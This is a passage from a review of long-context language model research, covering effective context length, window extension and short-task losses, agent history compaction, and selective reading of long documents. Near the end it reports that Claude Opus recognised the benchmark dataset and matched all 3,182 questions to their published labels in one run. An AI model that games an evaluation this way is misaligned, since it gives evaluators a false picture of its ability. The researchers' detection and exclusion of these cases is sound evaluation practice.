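A training text of 4,096 tokens therefore contains 4,095 pairs of tokens at distance 1 and only 96 at distance 4,000. Real collections are even more lopsided, because many documents are shorter than the window and contain no long distances. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted distances in a widely used training collection cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances in the upper half of that range made up less than 20% of the total, and those in the top quarter less than 5%.

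An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on the same data, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and one with 4,096. They measured each model's effective length by hiding four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthening it until the model could no longer find at least two of them. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion training tokens to reach the same length.

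An input of 1,400 tokens fits into both windows, so this is evidence that a larger training window can make a model more reliable on inputs that a smaller one also accepts. The reason is probably that the model with the larger window got more practice at that distance. A full text of 4,096 tokens contains 2,696 pairs of tokens that are 1,400 apart, while the same text cut into two halves contains 1,296. The larger window therefore gave about twice as much practice per training token, which is close to the model's actual advantage. When An and colleagues compared the two models at equal amounts of practice, their effective lengths were about the same. There were only two training runs, and finding two numbers out of four is a lenient test, but the agreement with the counts makes chance an unlikely explanation.

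By the same reasoning, a model should improve if it avoids the distances that were rare in training, even with its window unchanged. An and colleagues tested this with STRING, a method that replaces large distances with smaller ones that were more common in training when the model reads its input. In a toy input of nine tokens, distances 6, 7 and 8 are the rare ones, so STRING subtracts 3 from every distance of 3 or more. Some tokens then share a distance with much closer ones, so the method adds a small constant back to the shifted distances to keep the nearest words distinct.

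STRING raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on long-input benchmarks, including RULER, without further training. Both models already had windows of 128,000 tokens, but too little training on long distances between tokens had apparently kept them from using those windows fully.

The choice of training texts also affects benchmark scores. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-3B that had equal amounts of further training on short and long documents. Selecting the long documents with a scoring method instead of drawing them at random raised the model's RULER score from 78.6 to 81.9 and its HELMET score from 50.7 to 55.3.

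Longer training texts also seem to help some skills more than others. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) follows Qwen2.5-7B through the training that extended its window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. On inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the model got steadily better at finding facts, but its accuracy on a reasoning task that required ranking two people stayed at around 10%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. These inputs did not fit the original window, so the improvement at finding facts shows greater capacity rather than greater robustness.

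### Whether an extension harms short tasks

A larger window could also make a model worse at inputs that fit into its original window. Chen and colleagues found this in their 7-billion-parameter model, and its performance dropped further as the window grew. The table lists five tasks whose questions all fit into the original window. The first, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a short paragraph, and the other four are multiple-choice tests of reading and common sense.

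| Window after extension | BoolQ | Average of the four other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (original) | 76.1% | 61.6% |
| 8,192 | 73.2% | 60.7% |
| 16,384 | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| 32,768 | 64.7% | 58.5% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ scores fall most because the task depends on the exact order of words, which is harder for the model to detect when the positions are squeezed together. The training text also seems to matter. After training on a different collection of text, the model extended to 8,192 tokens scored 75.5% on BoolQ, close to the original model's score.

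Later methods compress positions less crudely. One changes the rotation speeds that encode position by different amounts in different dimensions, and another, YaRN, combines this with plain interpolation (*PoSE*, 2023). Developers can also include short documents in the training data. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, extending a model's window to 128,000 tokens lowered its average on seven short tasks from 60.1 to between 59.0 and 59.5. In a separate comparison, where about two thirds of the training tokens came from short documents, the average stayed between 59.8 and 60.0.

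A loss of half a point to a point is small, and *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) found a similar one in models that read images as well as text. Training on long documents alone lowered the short-task average from 66.47 to 65.48, and adding 20% short data removed the loss. *Flora* (2025) reports larger losses, with average drops of at least 8% on five short tasks for several extended models, compared with 3% to 4% for a model trained by its own method.

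*LongReD* (2025) attributes such losses to the model forgetting some of what it knew and to its internal representation of short texts drifting away from the original. Extended versions of Llama 3 8B whose internal states stayed closer to the original model's generally kept more of their short-task ability. This would explain why adding short documents helps, since they would train the model to keep processing short texts as it did before.

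In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch, with seven windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Models of the same size differed only in their window. They had the same starting weights and trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text from long books. Scores on short language tasks and knowledge questions rose up to a training window of about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. Forgetting can't explain the lower scores at larger windows, because each of these models had its window from the start.

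Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that a model learns to store less knowledge in its weights when its context contains more relevant text, because it can often look up what it needs there. In a control that supports this, they kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context. Both the early gain and the later loss disappeared, so sequence length alone can't be the cause. *SkyLadder* (2025) also found that shorter training windows generally gave better benchmark scores in models of about a billion parameters. Neither result shows that the same loss occurs in much larger models, or that developers can't remove it with more training.

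Uzunoglu and colleagues trained existing Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's own subject later did better when given helpful documents, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. The number of documents never changed, so the experiment tested the effect of relevance rather than window size. Still, it suggests that training a model to rely on its input could make it more vulnerable to conflicting information.

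*When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that adding long examples to the last stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, generally improved scores on short tasks. The model already had a window of 512,000 tokens, so the gain came from the examples and not from enlarging the window.

### Two versions of the same product in 2023

Most of these studies tested the extended models on short tasks, or on inputs too long for the original window. Liu and colleagues came closer to the ideal test by using commercial models that were available with two window sizes. The two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally well on inputs that fitted both windows, wherever the answer was in the input.

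The short-input scores of each pair were also nearly identical:

| Model | Window (tokens) | No passages | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4,000 | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16,000 | 56.0% | 88.6% |
| Claude 1.3 | 8,000 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 100,000 | 48.2% | 76.4% |

For these models, enlarging the window neither helped nor harmed performance on inputs that both versions could read. This contradicts any general rule that a larger window makes a model more reliable. The lack of effect is harder to explain, because neither company disclosed how the versions differed. For example, if OpenAI had trained one model for 16,000 tokens and sold it with two limits, the versions would score the same even if the long training had helped both. The models are also more than three years old.

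### More room for an agent's history

The clearest recent evidence for a larger window comes from agents. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Seed, a research division of the Chinese company ByteDance, gave agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks, such as reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves or writing large machine-checked proofs. The agents could submit work as they went and learn from the scores. Seed ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with a context limit of 200,000 tokens and again with a limit of a million. In both cases, the agent software, Claude Code, compacted the history when it neared the limit, and the agent could keep notes and files outside its context.

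The version with a million-token window scored higher at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. For comparison, Opus 4.8's average over all 134 tasks rose from 39.0 to 45.7 between the second and fourth hours. If the 42 tasks are typical, the larger window raised the score slightly less than two more hours of work would have at that stage. *EdgeBench* gives no margin of error for the difference, but a lead at every checkpoint is more convincing than a lead at one, even though the checkpoints come from the same runs.

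This experiment tests whether an agent benefits from more room for its history, not whether it resists padding. The additional text was a record of the agent's own work, including failed attempts and the judge's feedback, and much of it was useful. In another *EdgeBench* experiment, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a continuous history. On 17 tasks, one 12-hour run averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs. An agent could gain a lot from its history and still be easily disturbed by irrelevant text.

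*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) asked models to predict what users would do next, given between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens of each user's past behaviour. Longer histories did not consistently improve the predictions.

### Agents that keep their input short

The smaller limit in *EdgeBench* was 200,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues tested much lower total limits, from 48,000 tokens down to 8,000. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repairs, questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and customer service. One version of the agent kept its full history, and another compacted its history whenever that history reached a threshold.

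Compared with the full history, Opus's accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 combinations of task set and limit. The largest gain, 5.6 points, amounts to only five tasks in a set of 89. The losses on the 824 Wikipedia questions are stronger evidence, because both models did worse at all four limits, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Those questions require combining details from different articles, and a summary can easily omit one of those details.

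The most extreme version compacted its history after every action. Opus solved 70.2% of software repairs this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 84.4% to 82.4%. The median run's input never exceeded about 8,000 tokens.

Compaction hurt smaller models more. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, all five open models that Belcak and colleagues tested did worse on the software repairs. Most lost 4 to 13 percentage points, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mainly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

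Belcak and colleagues also describe a task on which compaction must fail. Suppose an agent has a tool that tosses a coin, and after many tosses someone asks for the result of a particular one. Coin tosses follow no pattern, so no summary of fixed length can preserve an unlimited number of them, and sooner or later the agent will lose the one it needs. Their solution is to save every message in a log that the agent can search, which keeps the information available without taking up space in the context. This works for the coin because the question specifies which toss to look up, but it works less well if the agent fails to identify something in the log as relevant.

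### Why the agent results differ

*EdgeBench* found that a larger window helps, and Belcak and colleagues found that agents can do without one. The results are compatible, mainly because the tasks differ in length. With full history, the median software repair reached only 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 48,000-token limit, the median run never triggered a summary, so on most tasks the agent lost no history. An agent that needs 32,000 tokens also can't benefit from raising its limit from 200,000 to a million. The 12-hour runs in *EdgeBench* produced far more history, and the agent had to keep learning from it.

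The quality of the summaries also matters. *CliffCompaction* (2026) tested Claude Code on coding tasks at its default limit of 200,000 tokens and with its input held to about 45,000. Its success rate was 73.0% at the default limit, 71.0% when its own compaction kept the input short, and 76.7% when the study's compaction method kept it equally short. The choice of method made a difference of almost 6 points, about as much as the larger window did in *EdgeBench*. *EdgeBench* also relied on Claude Code's compaction, so part of the larger window's advantage may have come from needing fewer of those summaries, and better summaries might have narrowed the gap.

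*AutoCompact* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Training a coding agent to decide when to compact its context raised its success rate with context limits of both 256,000 and 16,000 tokens.

An agent can also perform worse if its token budget is too small or if it keeps too much old text. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent with 9 billion parameters that often ended its search without a valid answer when its budget was 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000. Keeping every old search result in full within the larger budget also lowered its accuracy. The agent did best with the larger budget and a filter that removed old results but kept its reasoning.

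The right amount of history may depend on the model. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to edit an agent's history and found that stronger agents benefited from a fuller record, while weaker ones needed heavier compression. That fits the gain for Opus 4.8, a strong model, in *EdgeBench*. It seems to contradict the large losses of small models under tight compaction, but those models had to write their own summaries. A weak model may need a short history and still be unable to write a good summary.

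### Reading a long document in pieces

Compaction helps when the agent's own work fills the window. For tasks that start with a long document, Belcak and colleagues used selective reading. They saved the document as a text file and gave the agent only the question and the file's name. The agent could search the file for words and read passages of up to 8,000 characters, with compaction as a fallback. In one task, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence, then read 36 lines around a match.

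This resembles having a model recite the evidence before solving a problem, except that the agent never has the whole document in its input. The table compares putting the full document into the context with reading it selectively, mostly under a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied long documents) | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
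| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| Needle test (48,000-token limit) | 60.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |

Across all seven tests of this kind, the change for Opus ranged from −0.4 to +40 points. The 40-point gain is weak evidence about robustness because the needle test included documents of up to about 500,000 tokens, and Opus 4.5, with a window of 200,000, could not have read the longest ones in one piece. The longest inputs in BABILong, which reach a million tokens, were also too long to read in one piece. In these cases, selective reading got around a limit on capacity.

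AA-LCR is more informative because its documents average about 100,000 tokens per question, well within both models' windows. Opus still gained 19 points from reading selectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, gained only one. Opus's gain may not come entirely from shorter input, because it also wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when reading selectively, compared with an average of fewer than 500 when the full documents were in its context. A fairer comparison would let the model reason at similar length in both conditions.

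Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, report an even larger gap on questions that need nearly every line of the input. They used part of the Oolong benchmark, with inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, and compared Claude Opus 4.6 on its own with the same model inside two agent programs, Claude Code and Volt. Volt, which their company, Voltropy, develops, splits a long list into items, sends each to a separate model call and combines the answers with ordinary code, so no single call has to read the whole list.

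Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Opus 4.6 without an agent program averaged about 45.6, calculated from the two programs' reported advantages over it. Its score fell steeply beyond 65,000 tokens and was below 20 at the longest lengths, although later models score far higher on some tests at a million tokens. The window was the same size in all three conditions, so the difference came from how the system used the window.

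Ehrlich and Blackman were testing their own product, and the comparison has other weaknesses. They noticed that Opus sometimes recognised the public dataset behind the questions. In one run with Claude Code, it matched all 3,182 questions in the input to the published labels. They excluded such cases for the two agent programs but couldn't check for them when the model ran alone, because they had none of its reasoning. The exclusions increased Volt's lead over Claude Code from 2.3 points to 4.5.

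Both agent programs could also run code and pass simple items to a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Opus on its own could not do. They beat Opus by 11 to 13 points at 8,000 tokens, where length should hardly be a problem, and by 47 to 51 points at a million tokens. Most of their advantage on the longest inputs therefore appears only as the input grows, but some of it would exist at any length.
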